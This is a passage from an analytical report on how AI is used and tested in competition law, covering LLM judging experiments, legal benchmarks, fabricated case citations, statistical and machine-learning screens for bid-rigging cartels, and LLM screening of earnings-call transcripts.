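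GPT-5 also received findings of fact, a written argument from each side and the full text of the sources they cited, so it never had to search for a precedent or decide whether a witness was lying. The 200 runs were repeated samples from one model, so they show that GPT-5 is consistent on this case but provide little evidence about how it would perform on others.

### Weighing arguments

When precedent and sympathy conflict, LLMs seem to follow precedent more strictly than judges do. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested GPT-4o on an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had decided in earlier experiments. Half of the subjects saw a precedent that supported the conviction and half saw one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either remorseful and active in postwar reconciliation, or openly scornful of the court.

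When precedent favoured conviction, all the judges upheld the scornful defendant's conviction, but only 40% upheld the remorseful defendant's. GPT-4o upheld the scornful defendant's conviction 96% of the time and the remorseful defendant's 100% of the time. The students' decisions were much closer to GPT-4o's than to the judges'.

When the precedent favoured overturning the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it somewhat more often than the students did, though the difference could be chance. GPT-4o worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent because the full texts were too long for it. The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so judges were free to depart from them.

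In a 2025 study cited by Posner and Saran, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which party should win a series of invented disputes. The models often changed their answer when asked exactly the same question again, in some cases on up to half of the questions. Those models are now old, and GPT-5's 200 consistent decisions suggest progress, but they concern a single dispute that the experimenters designed to have one correct answer.

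### Whether strictness is a merit

For legal formalists, who think judges should apply the law as written, these results favour AI. Two defendants who did the same thing get the same outcome, however likeable they are, and a firm can predict what will happen to it.

Legal realists hold that judges do, and sometimes should, depart from the formal law for reasons of justice or policy. In the car accident case, for example, the judges, who took part in 2017 and 2018, applied the damages cap in 31% of their decisions when the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unfair to a badly injured woman. In 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Posner and Saran argue that an LLM's formalism is a danger to the rule of law if judges' resistance to bad rules helps the law develop, but they leave open whether such resistance does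 help.

They also tried to make GPT-4o decide like the professional judges by changing its instructions, and failed. One of their explanations is that models learn from textbooks and published opinions, which present judges as simply following the law.

How much this matters in competition law depends on the charge. The ban on bid rigging works much like Wyoming's rule, and there is little reason to treat builders who rig bids leniently because their managers are likeable. Merger law is closer to South Dakota's standard, since someone has to weigh a deal's likely benefits against its likely harm. A model that always picks the textbook answer could misjudge mergers, and the experiments can't show how often, because they score every departure from the textbook as an error.

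### Giving reasons

Posner and Saran read the short opinions that GPT-5 wrote with its decisions and found them clear, accurate and well written in every case. GPT-4o had made some errors. Posner and Saran also describe a 2025 study by Nyarko and colleagues in which a group of law professors preferred an LLM's answers over other professors' answers to students' questions about contract law.

Good written reasons are weak evidence of how a decision came about. In the war crimes experiment, the judges never mentioned sympathy in their opinions, although it clearly affected their votes. An LLM's explanation may also leave out the real cause. A better test is to change one fact that should matter, or one that shouldn't, and see whether the decision changes. The experimenters did this with the defendants' personalities.

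Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, warn that a model can reach the right legal answer through invalid steps. They want tests to examine the result, the reasoning and constraints such as fairness. LLMs passed a law exam some years ago, but that mostly shows they can reach the right result. Testing the reasoning is slow because experts have to write detailed marking schemes by hand. *PLawBench* (2026) has about 12,500 marking items for 850 questions, and its January results showed that models still struggled with legal knowledge and reasoning.

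### Invented citations

An LLM writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. Case citations follow a strict pattern of party names, volume numbers and page numbers, so a model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. The model doesn't check the citation against court records unless it uses a search tool.

A model probably hallucinates less when it is given the relevant documents. On Harvey's tasks, which supply them, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 0.06 material hallucinations per task. That rate doesn't show that an official could safely ask the same model to name a precedent from memory.

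RAG reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it, because the system can fetch the wrong case, misread the right one or add a claim that no source supports. In two Stanford studies from 2024, Dahl and colleagues found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of legal queries, and Magesh and colleagues found rates of 17% to 33% for commercial research tools with RAG. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* still quotes the figures for commercial tools. The studies used different questions, so the gap between their results doesn't precisely measure RAG's effect, and the models they tested are long out of date.

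More recently, Drozdov and colleagues found that in 4.3% of runs, an agent with search tools met every item on the checklist but failed because a citation had a dead link or led to something other than the authority it named. This figure excludes answers with bad citations that also failed for other reasons.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known database of invented citations in court. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The number of cases he logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

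The fall is probably real, although the last figure covers little more than half a quarter. It is harder to say how common the problem is. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin explains that he tracks legal decisions, which capture only a small part of all fake citations. A fake citation is counted only if somebody notices it and a court mentions it. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI, so the count can't yield an error rate. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, adds that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and that AI also makes subtler mistakes, such as arguments that hurt the client. Courts may not comment on weak arguments, which are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

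Public prosecutors make these mistakes too. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the precedent came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory".

### Why long tasks are harder to trust

Suppose an agent prepares the case against the road builders in ten steps, from collecting the tenders to drafting the charges. Assume each step is 97% reliable, errors are independent, and one error ruins the result. The chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.97^10, or about 74%. It falls to about 54% with 20 steps and 22% with 50.

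A check after each step can help a great deal if the checker is good. The table assumes that whenever the checker catches an error, someone corrects it before the next step.

| Share of errors the checker catches | Errors left per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 3% | 74% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 78% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 94% |
| 95% | 0.15% | 99% |

The second row could describe a model that checks its own work and repeats most of its misunderstandings. A person, or a program that looks up every citation in a court database, is more likely to catch what the model missed. Checkers can also raise false alarms, which somebody then has to investigate. If a checker wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, about 40% of flawless ten-step runs will include at least one false alarm.

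One review at the end could do as well if it caught the same share of faulty results, but this would be harder. The reviewer would have to find a small mistake from the second step in a long, fluent document and then redo everything that depended on it. If the review caught only 40% of the faulty results, the chance of a correct outcome would be 84%. A final review would also come too late if the agent had already sent a letter or alerted a suspect.

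Errors are rarely independent. If a model had an independent 96.3% chance of satisfying each of 60 checklist items, it would complete about 10% of its tasks. Gemini 4 Argon completed 27%. Differences in task length explain some of the gap, but the model's mistakes also seem to cluster in certain tasks. Assuming independence therefore overestimates how many tasks fail. It may also underestimate how badly they fail, since a single misunderstanding can cause many errors at once.

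Taking more steps doesn't make an agent reliable. In the tests by Drozdov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 came first with about 12 rounds of work per question, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 rounds and got 15.5% right. The stronger agents spent their effort reading and verifying sources, and the weaker ones kept searching. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in legal agents, reports that little is known about how reliable such systems are over several steps.

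There is also little evidence on how well people and models work together. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 experiment in which Schwarcz and colleagues gave advanced law students either a RAG tool or a reasoning model for tasks such as drafting letters and analysing complaints. Productivity gains ranged from about 30% to more than 100%. How many of the AI's errors the students caught matters just as much to an antitrust authority, but productivity figures don't measure it.

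### Tests on competition law itself

Far less evidence is available on competition law. Legal Research Bench has no antitrust category, but Harvey's benchmark does. In one of its public tasks, *Extract Relevant Product Market Definitions from Precedent Antitrust Decisions for Pharma Merger*, the agent reads six precedent documents and writes a memo applying them to the products of two drug companies. In another, *Antitrust Risk Assessment and HSR Filing Strategy for Specialty Chemicals Merger*, the agent works from a file of 12 documents to write four of its own, including a risk memo and a timetable for the merger filing. The task closest to cartel work may be one listed in *harveyai/lab* (Marten, 2026), in which the agent extracts pricing data from documents produced in a case.

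The results for this category can't be relied on because Artificial Analysis uses only five private tasks for each area of practice. An agent that could complete 20% of all antitrust tasks would have about a one in three chance of failing all five.

General legal scores are a poor substitute for scores on competition law, partly because models' accuracy varies so much between fields. In the study by Drozdov and colleagues, the average model got 44% of health law questions fully right but only 15% of family law questions. Those figures don't indicate where competition law would fall. The questions also cover only US law in English, so the results don't show how a model would handle EU law or a file in Polish.

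AI can also make mistakes in market definition, where an authority decides which products and places belong to a market before judging whether a firm dominates it. Suppose one company sells 40,000 of the 50,000 tonnes of asphalt that builders in a province buy each year. Its share is 80%. If builders could just as easily buy from the neighbouring province, where other companies sell 150,000 tonnes, its share is 20%. Deciding which market is correct requires economic evidence of what customers would do if prices rose. A model can summarise earlier decisions perfectly and still define the market incorrectly, and the mistake would affect every later step of the analysis.

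Benchmark files contain a known number of planted problems, and the checklist is written to match them. In a real cartel file, nobody knows how many incriminating messages there are, and the people who wrote them may have used code words. A high score on planted problems therefore doesn't measure the precision or recall of a search for real ones. Harvey's tasks also put the agent in the role of a law firm advising a client. A competition authority has to consider whether its suspect might be innocent, and a checklist of risks to report doesn't test whether the agent does this.

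### Where current systems stand on Eliot's scale

Most legal AI in 2026 fits Eliot's Level 3, where software does some legal reasoning but still assists a lawyer. In 2020, Eliot found mainly prototypes at this level. Ordinary commercial models now draft memos, compare precedents and argue from evidence.

Some systems could reasonably be called Level 4, which requires a system to reason without human help in a limited legal field. Agents on Harvey's tasks receive a short instruction and return finished work without asking any questions. Gemini 4 Argon takes an average of 29 minutes. Eliot set no minimum accuracy and never settled how small a field could be. GPT-5 made no errors in 200 decisions on which state's law applied, and ChatGPT was at least comparable to lawyers at research. The Vals AI and Artificial Analysis leaderboards for Harvey's tasks don't include human lawyers, so a busy associate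 might also fail most of the tasks.

The case against is stronger. If an agent completes 27% of its tasks, someone has to read all of its work to find out which ones, so it is hardly working without human help. In the choice-of-law experiment, people had already established the facts, gathered the law and written the arguments for both sides. If the task that remained counts as a legal field, it is about as trivial as checking whether bids arrived before a deadline. The tests also don't require the model to recognise which field a question belongs to.

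LLMs cover many fields of law but do not reach Level 5, which requires human-level reasoning in every field. The best model in the hardest field of Legal Research Bench got only 24% of the questions fully right.

To justify a Level 4 label for bid rigging, a seller would need to test the system on complete case files it had never seen, including files on innocent firms. Experienced cartel lawyers would have to work through the same files under the same marking rules. The system would have to match the lawyers' scores without anyone correcting its work.

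## Finding suspected cartels in bids and prices

Honest builders base their bids on their own costs, which differ because, for example, one firm has idle machines near the site while another would have to hire them. Their bids therefore tend to spread out. In a rigged tender, only the chosen winner has to work out a real price. The other firms submit cover bids, which they intend to lose. The easiest way to produce one is to add a few per cent to the winner's price, so cover bids tend to bunch together. The cartel may also leave a clear gap between the winner's bid and the rest, so that the chosen firm wins even if the buyer also scores bids on quality.

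*Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) describes Swiss cartels whose members met as often as once a week. In some cases each member brought a draft bid, and the group used the average of the drafts to set the winning and losing bids.

### Two screens

The coefficient of variation measures how widely bids spread around their average, and the relative distance measures how far the winner stands apart from the losers:

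- Coefficient of variation = standard deviation of all bids / mean of all bids
- Relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) / standard deviation of the losing bids

Rigging should lower the coefficient of variation and raise the relative distance. Suppose four of the five road builders bid 100, 106, 107 and 108 for a contract, in units of €100,000. The mean is 105.25 and the standard deviation is about 3.59, so the coefficient of variation is about 3.4%. The gap between the two lowest bids is 6 and the standard deviation of the losing bids is 1, so the relative distance is 6.

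In a second tender, the bids are 100, 104, 111 and 120. The mean is 108.75 and the standard deviation is about 8.77, so the coefficient of variation is about 8.1%. The gap between the two lowest bids is 4 and the standard deviation of the losing bids is about 8.02, so the relative distance is about 0.5. On both screens, the first tender looks rigged and the second looks honest.

Real tenders are harder to separate. In a market that Imhof and colleagues call Swiss A, the median coefficient of variation was 4.6% for rigged tenders and 6.5% for honest ones. In a Brazilian market for oil construction contracts, the medians were 6.1% and 16.1%. Flagging tenders below 5.5% would sort the typical Swiss A tenders correctly but miss the typical rigged tender in Brazil. Raising the cut-off to 10% would catch that tender but also flag more than three quarters of the honest tenders in Swiss A.

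The relative distance is more erratic. Its median in Swiss A was nearly the same for rigged tenders (0.63) as for honest ones (0.57). When the losing bids are almost equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and one honest tender in another Swiss market scored 270.

### Combining screens with machine learning

No single screen is reliable, so researchers compute several for each tender. Imhof and colleagues use nine, including the percentage gap between the highest and lowest bids and a measure of how lopsided the bids are. A program then learns from past tenders, labelled rigged or honest, how to weigh the screens. It often does this by building many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the screens, and taking the majority result.

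In 2019, Huber and Imhof's program classified 84% of all tenders correctly this way. The cartels they studied were complete, meaning that every bidder belonged. When Wallimann and colleagues applied such methods to incomplete cartels in 2022, accuracy fell to between 61% and 77%.

An honest bidder can obscure a cartel's pattern. If an honest fifth firm had bid 115 in the first tender, the coefficient of variation would have risen from 3.4% to 5.0%, and the relative distance would have dropped from 6 to about 1.5. Wallimann and colleagues therefore also computed the screens for every possible subgroup of bidders. In this example, one of the five possible groups of four is the cartel, which still has a coefficient of variation of 3.4% and a relative distance of 6. The subgroup screens improved accuracy by only four or five percentage points. One likely reason is that when a program examines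 more groups, more honest ones will look suspicious by chance.

Accuracy also tends to fall when a model is used in a country other than the one it was trained on. In 2023 Huber and Imhof trained a model on images of how firms' bids relate to one another. It was right 95% of the time on new cases from the same country and 84% of the time on cases from a different one. An authority that has never caught a cartel in its own road-building market needs a model that still works there after being trained on another country's cases.

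### A network of tenders

The usual machine-learning methods analyse each tender separately. But cartels rarely rig only one contract, and the same firms repeatedly bid in the same tenders. The graph attention network of Imhof and colleagues therefore links tenders that have mostly the same bidders. Each tender is a node, or point in the network, and the links vary in strength.

The first number is the number of bidders the two tenders share, divided by the number of different firms that bid in either. If firms A, B, C and D bid in one tender and A, B, C and E in another, they share three of five firms, which gives 0.6. The second number is a time factor, e^(−d²/λ), where d is the time between the tenders and the program learns λ from the data. If λ were 4 and the tenders were two years apart, the factor would be about 0.37. The link's score is the product of the two numbers, about 0.22 in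 this example.

The program then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A tender also counts as its own neighbour, with a score of 1, so in this example its own data would weigh about 2.2 times as much as the other tender's. Thirty similar neighbours together can easily outweigh the tender's own data.

Next, the program turns each tender's screens into a longer list of numbers and uses the weights to blend that list with its neighbours' lists. It does this twice, so each list also reflects the neighbours of its neighbours, and then classifies the tender as rigged or honest. If the road builders' bids looked honest in one tender, the program could still detect the cartel from suspicious bids in the tenders before and after it. Too much blending makes all tenders look alike. In the main test, accuracy was 78% with one round of blending, 91% with two and 83% with four.

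### Tests in unfamiliar markets

The data cover about 5,900 tenders in 13 markets. Imhof and colleagues count seven countries, although their tables list only six: Switzerland, Japan, Brazil, Finland, Sweden and the United States. For each test, they trained the network on all but one market in a group and then applied it to the one left out.

The network's accuracy averaged 91% across eight markets, four in Switzerland and four in the Japanese region of Okinawa. An older method that used only the screens averaged 76%. With markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden added, the network's average fell to 84% and the older method's to 74%. The paper describes this larger test as covering 12 markets, but its tables list 11.

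Averages hide large differences between markets. The table below separates rigged tenders from honest ones. Its first row uses the eight-market test, and the other rows use the models with more training data.

| Market | Rigged tenders caught | Honest tenders flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland and Okinawa, pooled | 92% | 9% |
| Finland, road construction | 82% | 32% |
| Sweden, road construction | 71% | 28% |
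| Brazil, oil construction | 50% | 22% |
| Ohio, school milk | 22% | 27% |
| California, road construction | No known cartel | 6% |

In the Ohio milk tenders, the network was more likely to flag an honest tender than a rigged one. Its accuracy was 62%, lower than the 78% it would have scored by never flagging anything. Most of the tenders had only three bids, which gave the network little pattern to detect. Some cartel members probably did not bid at all instead of submitting cover bids. Milk is also a standard product, unlike a road, and Imhof and colleagues suspect that models transfer better between countries than between industries.

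Imhof and colleagues used the Californian data to check for false alarms. No authority has uncovered a cartel in that market, and an earlier statistical study found no sign of one. The network flagged 78 of 1,245 tenders when the researchers labelled the market honest and 11 when they labelled it rigged. A trained model's flags should not depend on the label, and the researchers do not explain the difference. Both numbers are reassuringly low, though nobody has proved that the market was free of cartels.

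Accuracy in a new market would probably be lower than 91%. That figure comes from the best of dozens of technical settings, whose accuracy ranged from 79% to 91%. An authority searching an unfamiliar market would not know which setting to choose. The best setting for the eight markets was not the best one for the larger group.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. Japan's authority established collusion in only one of the four Okinawan markets. For the others, Imhof and colleagues rely on an earlier study that used similar screens. That study suggests that rigging continued in one market after the official investigation, so some of the network's 36 false alarms there may be real cartels. In one Swiss market, the network classified 76 tenders as honest that were labelled as rigged. Some of these labels seem to be wrong, because cartel members are known to have sometimes competed when they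 expected many outside bidders.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose an authority screens 10,000 tenders, of which 5% are rigged, and the screen correctly classifies 85% of the rigged tenders and 85% of the honest ones. It flags 425 of the 500 rigged tenders and 1,425 of the 9,500 honest ones, so only 23% of its 1,850 flags are correct. If 20% of the tenders were rigged, 1,700 of its 2,900 flags would be correct, or 59%.

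In the main test, about 60% of tenders were labeled rigged, a far higher share than in either example, and 94% of the network's flags were correct. If the network had the same error rates in a market where 5% of tenders were rigged, only about 35% of its flags would be correct.

Nobody knows the true share of rigged tenders in most markets, and it may sometimes be high. *Measuring Competition in Public Procurement* (Halvorson, 2026) reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found signs of cover bidding in at least a third of the highway contracts examined, at a cost of about $1.19 billion. If a third of tenders were rigged, 74% of the flags from the 85% screen would be correct.

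A flag is more likely to be correct if the authority starts with markets where cartels are more likely, or with tenders that a buyer has already reported. The authority can also wait for repeated flags. If the same firms rig either all their tenders or none, and the screen's errors are independent, one flag raises the probability of a cartel from 5% to 23%, a second to 63% and a third to about 91%. In practice the errors are not independent. If the road builders buy their asphalt from the same plant, their honest bids may look suspicious every time, and the third flag then adds much less than in this calculation.

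The base rate also affects how to read the error rates that some authorities now publish, according to Schrepel and Ribera Martinez. Precision measured on a test set full of known cartels will be much higher than precision in everyday use. Recall and the false-positive rate are more useful because an outsider can combine them with any assumed share of rigged tenders to estimate precision. The 2026 survey also asked authorities what they could not have achieved without their tools, and some named a case they would not have opened. Such a case is a good sign that a tool can find something, but it doesn't show how many false leads the tool also produced.

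### BRAVA and its relatives

Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, runs one of the best-documented systems, BRAVA (Bid Rigging Algorithm for Vigilance in Antitrust), which its staff describe in the OECD's *Ex Officio Investigations* (2024). BRAVA uses supervised learning to classify bids as probably collusive or competitive. Its inputs include more than 20 screens, some from academic research and some that the staff devised. It also uses data from company registers and from a map of the links between firms, their managers and the sectors they work in.

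The CNMC's procurement database held more than 3.5 million contracts in 2024. It also includes losing bids, which the CNMC receives through a private channel. Most procurement databases contain only winning bids, but both the coefficient of variation and the relative distance require losing bids as well.

The staff say that BRAVA's models had a success rate of at least 90% in tests. They don't report precision or recall, so the figure is hard to interpret. If 5% of the test bids had been collusive, a program that never flagged anything would have scored 95%. And if the models wrongly flagged even 10% of honest bids, they would produce 100,000 false flags in a million honest bids.

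Much therefore depends on where the CNMC applies BRAVA. Analysts can use it on tenders that a buyer or whistleblower has reported, where a cartel is already more likely. They can also run it across a whole sector to look for stable cartels, whose members have little reason to confess. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Levelling the playing field?*, the CNMC's president said in February 2026 that BRAVA had been used in cases that ended in sanctions. This could mean that BRAVA discovered those cartels or that it helped with cases the CNMC already had.

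Brazil's authority, CADE, began its Cérebro project in 2014. Staff collected data from websites and from other public bodies and organised it by firm and by tender. The data includes who owns each firm, which firms repeatedly bid together and which IP addresses they use. An IP address identifies a connection to the internet, so two supposed rivals that submit bids from the same address may be coordinating. An analyst can understand and check a clue like this much more easily than a score built from 20 screens.

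Cérebro's best-known result is Operation Novo Rumo, an investigation prompted by unusual patterns among highway engineering firms. It eventually led to proceedings against 16 companies and 15 individuals. This is good evidence that the system can produce a lead worth pursuing.

Russia's Federal Antimonopoly Service has begun using AI in a system called Antikartel, according to CNews' *В России ИИ начал искать картельные сговоры при госзакупках* (2026), a news report from 16 October. The service had opened 12 cases with it, another 31 investigations were under way, and regional offices were checking 117 further files. These figures come from a deputy prime minister's office and don't include the number of flags that officials dismissed, so nobody can calculate the system's precision from them.

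Catalonia's competition authority trained a neural network called ERICCA on cartels from Switzerland, Italy and Japan, as Schrepel describes in *Computational Antitrust*. The authority will therefore face the problem that Imhof and colleagues studied, of using a model in one country after training it on cartels from others.

Japan's competition authority compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. When two honest bids are almost equal, chance largely decides which is lower, so narrow winners and narrow losers should be similar in other ways. If the narrow winners consistently have less work already under contract, the firms may be taking turns winning. This test can detect such rotation even when the spread of bids looks normal, but it needs many close contests.

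### Explaining a flag

An official who receives a flag will want to know why it was raised. Schrepel reports that BRAVA uses two common explanation methods, LIME and SHAP. Both estimate which inputs mattered by varying the inputs and measuring how the output changes, without examining the model's internal workings.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many slightly altered copies of the tender, for example with a higher coefficient of variation or a smaller gap between the lowest bids, and runs the model on each copy to get a score. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to those scores, giving more importance to copies that closely resemble the original, and reports the formula's weights as the explanation.

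SHAP divides the score among the inputs using a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised to share a group's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose the model gives an average tender a 10% chance of being rigged. Learning only the coefficient of variation would raise this to 40%, learning only the relative distance to 30%, and learning both to 90%.

The coefficient of variation adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so SHAP gives it the average, 45. The relative distance adds 20 points if it comes first and 50 if it comes second, so it gets 35. Together they account for the whole rise of 80 points. With 20 inputs there are far too many orders to try them all, so programs usually use shortcuts or try only a sample of the orders.

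These explanations can differ from how the model actually reached its result. LIME's simple formula may fit badly if the model responds only to a particular combination of inputs, and a different random set of copies may produce different weights. In the SHAP example, 30 of the 80 points came only from the combination of the two screens, but the result shows a separate contribution for each.

Both methods are less reliable when inputs overlap. The coefficient of variation and the gap between the highest and lowest bids measure nearly the same thing, so the methods can divide credit between them almost arbitrarily. The methods may also test combinations that no real tender could have, such as tightly bunched bids with a huge gap between the highest and lowest.

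Schrepel warns that such explanations may be "performative", meaning after-the-fact justifications that lawyers can't meaningfully evaluate. He adds that Spain is working on the problem. A perfect explanation of the model might show that closely bunched bids added 45 points to the score, but an investigator would still have to answer the main legal question, which is whether the bids were close because of an agreement or because of similar costs.

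According to the 2026 Wolters Kluwer blog post *Competition Agencies Compute. The Law Still Assumes They Read*, nobody outside a competition authority can examine the data and design choices that lead a screen to flag one market and not another.

### Tracking prices

Authorities can look for suspected cartels in the published prices of shops and airlines, which don't submit bids. Chile's authority collects daily prices for more than 80,000 products from the web and looks for anomalies. Colombia's SABUESO system does the same for flights and for supermarket chains such as Éxito and Jumbo. Pakistan's authority looks for structural breaks, which are points where the pattern in a price suddenly changes.

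A cartel might produce such a break when it forms. Prices may jump without any rise in costs, or several sellers may stop reacting to one another's discounts. But a break can have many innocent explanations. If the wholesale price of sugar rises, every supermarket may raise its own price within days. One chain may also follow another's prices, which is generally lawful if they have no agreement or secret contact. Shelf prices are harder to interpret than several firms' bids for the same contract because they mix the effects of costs, demand, taxes and promotions.

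The number of products makes the base-rate problem worse. If a system raised a false alarm for one in a thousand products each day, Chile's 80,000 products would generate 80 false alarms daily, or about 29,000 a year. An authority would have to rank the alarms, look for those that involve several sellers at once, or watch only the markets it already has reason to suspect. The data can still be useful once there is a case, because they may show exactly when each firm changed its price.

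Pricing software adds another difficulty, since programs might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project reports that authorities have started running experiments on this behavior instead of only commenting on it. A price tracker could detect the high prices but could not show whether anyone had agreed to them.

### What the screens miss

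Supervised models learn from cartels that authorities have already caught. The CNMC decided only 35 bid-rigging cases between 2010 and 2025, according to its staff's note in the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026). Those cases might include thousands of bids, but bids from the same cartel resemble one another, so a model trained on them would have examples of only a few dozen ways of rigging a tender. Careful cartels may also behave differently from those caught through carelessness or a member's confession. If an authority adds new cases to the training data, and a screen found most of them, the model will keep getting better at finding the kind of cartel it already detects.

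Many tenders also have too few bids for the nine screens, which need at least three. The average number of bidders per tender in Spain fell from 4.09 in 2019 to 2.9 in 2024, and 44% of Spanish procedures had a single bidder in 2023. A lone bid may result from a cartel whose other members stayed away, but there is no spread to measure with only one bid.

A Spanish aerial firefighting cartel operated from 1999 to 2018. The case began when an insider came forward with documents, and a court convicted twelve senior managers and owners in 2025. In some tenders, only the chosen firm bid. In others, all the members refused to bid to force the government to offer better terms. A screen for the spread of bids would have had no spread to measure in those tenders, though a record of which firms had stopped bidding might have looked odd.

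Halvorson recommends using records of that kind, along with price patterns and maps of which firms keep bidding together. The CNMC also plans to compare the technical texts that winners and losers submit, since firms that don't expect to win may copy from one another.

These methods require data that authorities often lack. Practitioners told Halvorson that fragmented records and unclear responsibility were bigger obstacles than technology, and Schrepel and Ribera Martinez reach a similar conclusion from their survey. The CNMC wants the law to guarantee competition authorities direct access to public procurement databases.

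The CNMC wants governments to publish less about who bid and how much, because cartel members can use these details to check that everyone is keeping to their agreement. It has a good point, but less public data would make it harder for independent researchers to test the screens.

Cartels can adapt too. Suppose the honest bids for a contract would be 85, 88.4, 94.35 and 102. If the four firms agree to raise every bid by about 17.6%, they submit 100, 104, 111 and 120, the same bids that looked honest earlier. The coefficient of variation is still 8.1% and the relative distance is still 0.5. The nine screens used by Imhof and colleagues don't depend on the general level of prices, so none of them would change, even though the province would overpay by €1.5 million.

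This trick takes more effort than ordinary cover bidding. Every firm has to prepare a realistic estimate, and if the firms also take turns winning, someone has to swap the bids without creating a new pattern. An authority could respond by comparing the winning price with an independent cost estimate or with prices in other provinces. Keeping the exact screens secret would make evasion harder, but it would also make it harder for an accused firm to challenge a flag.

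### Level of autonomy

On Eliot's scale, a spreadsheet that calculates the coefficient of variation is at Level 1. BRAVA and the graph attention network are at Level 2 because they use advanced statistics but do no legal reasoning, such as assessing whether two builders had a lawful reason to bid together. Raising their accuracy to 99% would make them far more useful but would not move them to Level 3.

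The scale of Parasuraman and colleagues describes them better, with high grades for gathering and analysing data and low ones for choosing and carrying out an action. Imhof and colleagues note that authorities need suspicion against identifiable firms before a dawn raid, and that flags on individual tenders can help supply it. A person still has to decide whether the suspicion is strong enough.

Tenders that a screen doesn't flag get much less human attention. In the example with 10,000 tenders, analysts would receive 1,850 flags and probably never look at the other 8,150 tenders, which include 75 rigged ones. For those tenders, the screen in effect makes the final decision unless a complaint or confession draws attention to them. Analysts could check a random sample, but a sample of 200 would contain only about two rigged tenders, and the analysts would have to recognise them without the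 screen's help.

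## Searching public statements and the court test for a dawn raid

Cartel members usually talk in secret, but rivals can also coordinate in public. Many listed companies hold earnings calls, in which managers present the quarter's results and answer investment analysts' questions. Competitors can listen too. If the head of one cement maker tells investors that the industry must raise prices and that the firm will go first, its rivals learn its plan and know that it wants them to follow.

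Much of this talk is legitimate, because shareholders want to know about prices and competition. In *Collusive Content in Corporate Communications*, Azevedo, Harrington and Rusu (2026) look for statements that link a firm's restraint to what its competitors or the whole industry should do. In 2008, for example, a Delta vice-president told investors that the airline had to cut capacity "in conjunction with the other carriers" because its own cuts would not be enough. Such talk can affect customers. An earlier study that the paper cites found that when all the airlines on a route had talked of "capacity discipline" or something similar, they offered about 2% fewer seats in the next quarter.

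### Counting word pairs

The simplest way to search this material is to count telling phrases. In *Public Communication and Collusion*, Duso, Harrington and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 300,000 transcripts of earnings calls from around the world between 2004 and 2022. They counted bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring words, that refer to a firm's strategy or its competitors, such as "raise price" and "competitor should". A firm's quarterly score is the number of times these pairs appear in its statements, so an authority can start with the highest-scoring firms.

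The method takes few resources and anyone with the list can repeat it, but it ignores meaning. If the program treats singular and plural alike, a manager's statement that "We won't raise prices just because analysts think our competitors should" scores two, the same as "Our competitors should raise prices." A statement that the whole sector has to stop selling so cheaply scores zero unless one of its word pairs is on the list.

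Duso and colleagues give examples of suspicious statements that their method can identify. The examples show that word counts can produce leads, but not how many high scores are false alarms.

### Letting a language model read

Azevedo and colleagues instead used an LLM, which can take context into account. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, 498,602 transcripts of earnings calls and other company events. Listening to them all would take 43 years. They prompted the model to look for signs that a company was trying to coordinate with competitors to limit capacity or keep prices high, and to give a score from 0 to 100 with supporting excerpts.

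The scores were partly random, so when a transcript scored at least 75, the researchers had the model read it ten more times. They kept the transcripts whose average score stayed at 75 or above. Harrington, an economist who studies cartels, then read the excerpts from the 301 transcripts with the highest averages.

| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Full archive | 498,602 |
| Scored at least 75 on the first reading | 4,360 |
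| Averaged at least 75 over 11 readings | 600 |
| Audited by Harrington | 301 |
| Confirmed as containing collusive content | 109 |

Precision in the audited group was therefore 36%. That is a useful rate for such rare statements, especially because Harrington could dismiss false leads after reading a few excerpts. In 163 of the 192 transcripts he rejected, the company had discussed its own conduct or the state of the market without connecting it to what competitors should do. The excerpts from the other 29 contained nothing relevant. But Harrington was the only auditor, and he knew the model had given every transcript a high score.

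Recall was much worse. The first reading flagged 42 (31%) of the 135 transcripts that experts had labelled collusive, and only 17 (13%) remained after the repeated readings. Repetition also reduced the false positives among 254 harmless transcripts from eight to one.

These labelled transcripts came only from airlines and the parent company of the truck-rental firm U-Haul, so the error rates may not apply to other industries. If the model had wrongly kept one in 254 transcripts across the whole archive, it would have produced almost 2,000 false flags, but it kept only 600 transcripts in total, so its false-positive rate must have been lower there than in the test.

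The model may have read about famous cases during its training, but only 21 of the 109 confirmed transcripts came from episodes that others had already documented. In one of the other 88 transcripts, from 2018, the barge operator Kirby said it had retired old vessels and added, "we need the industry to mirror our actions".

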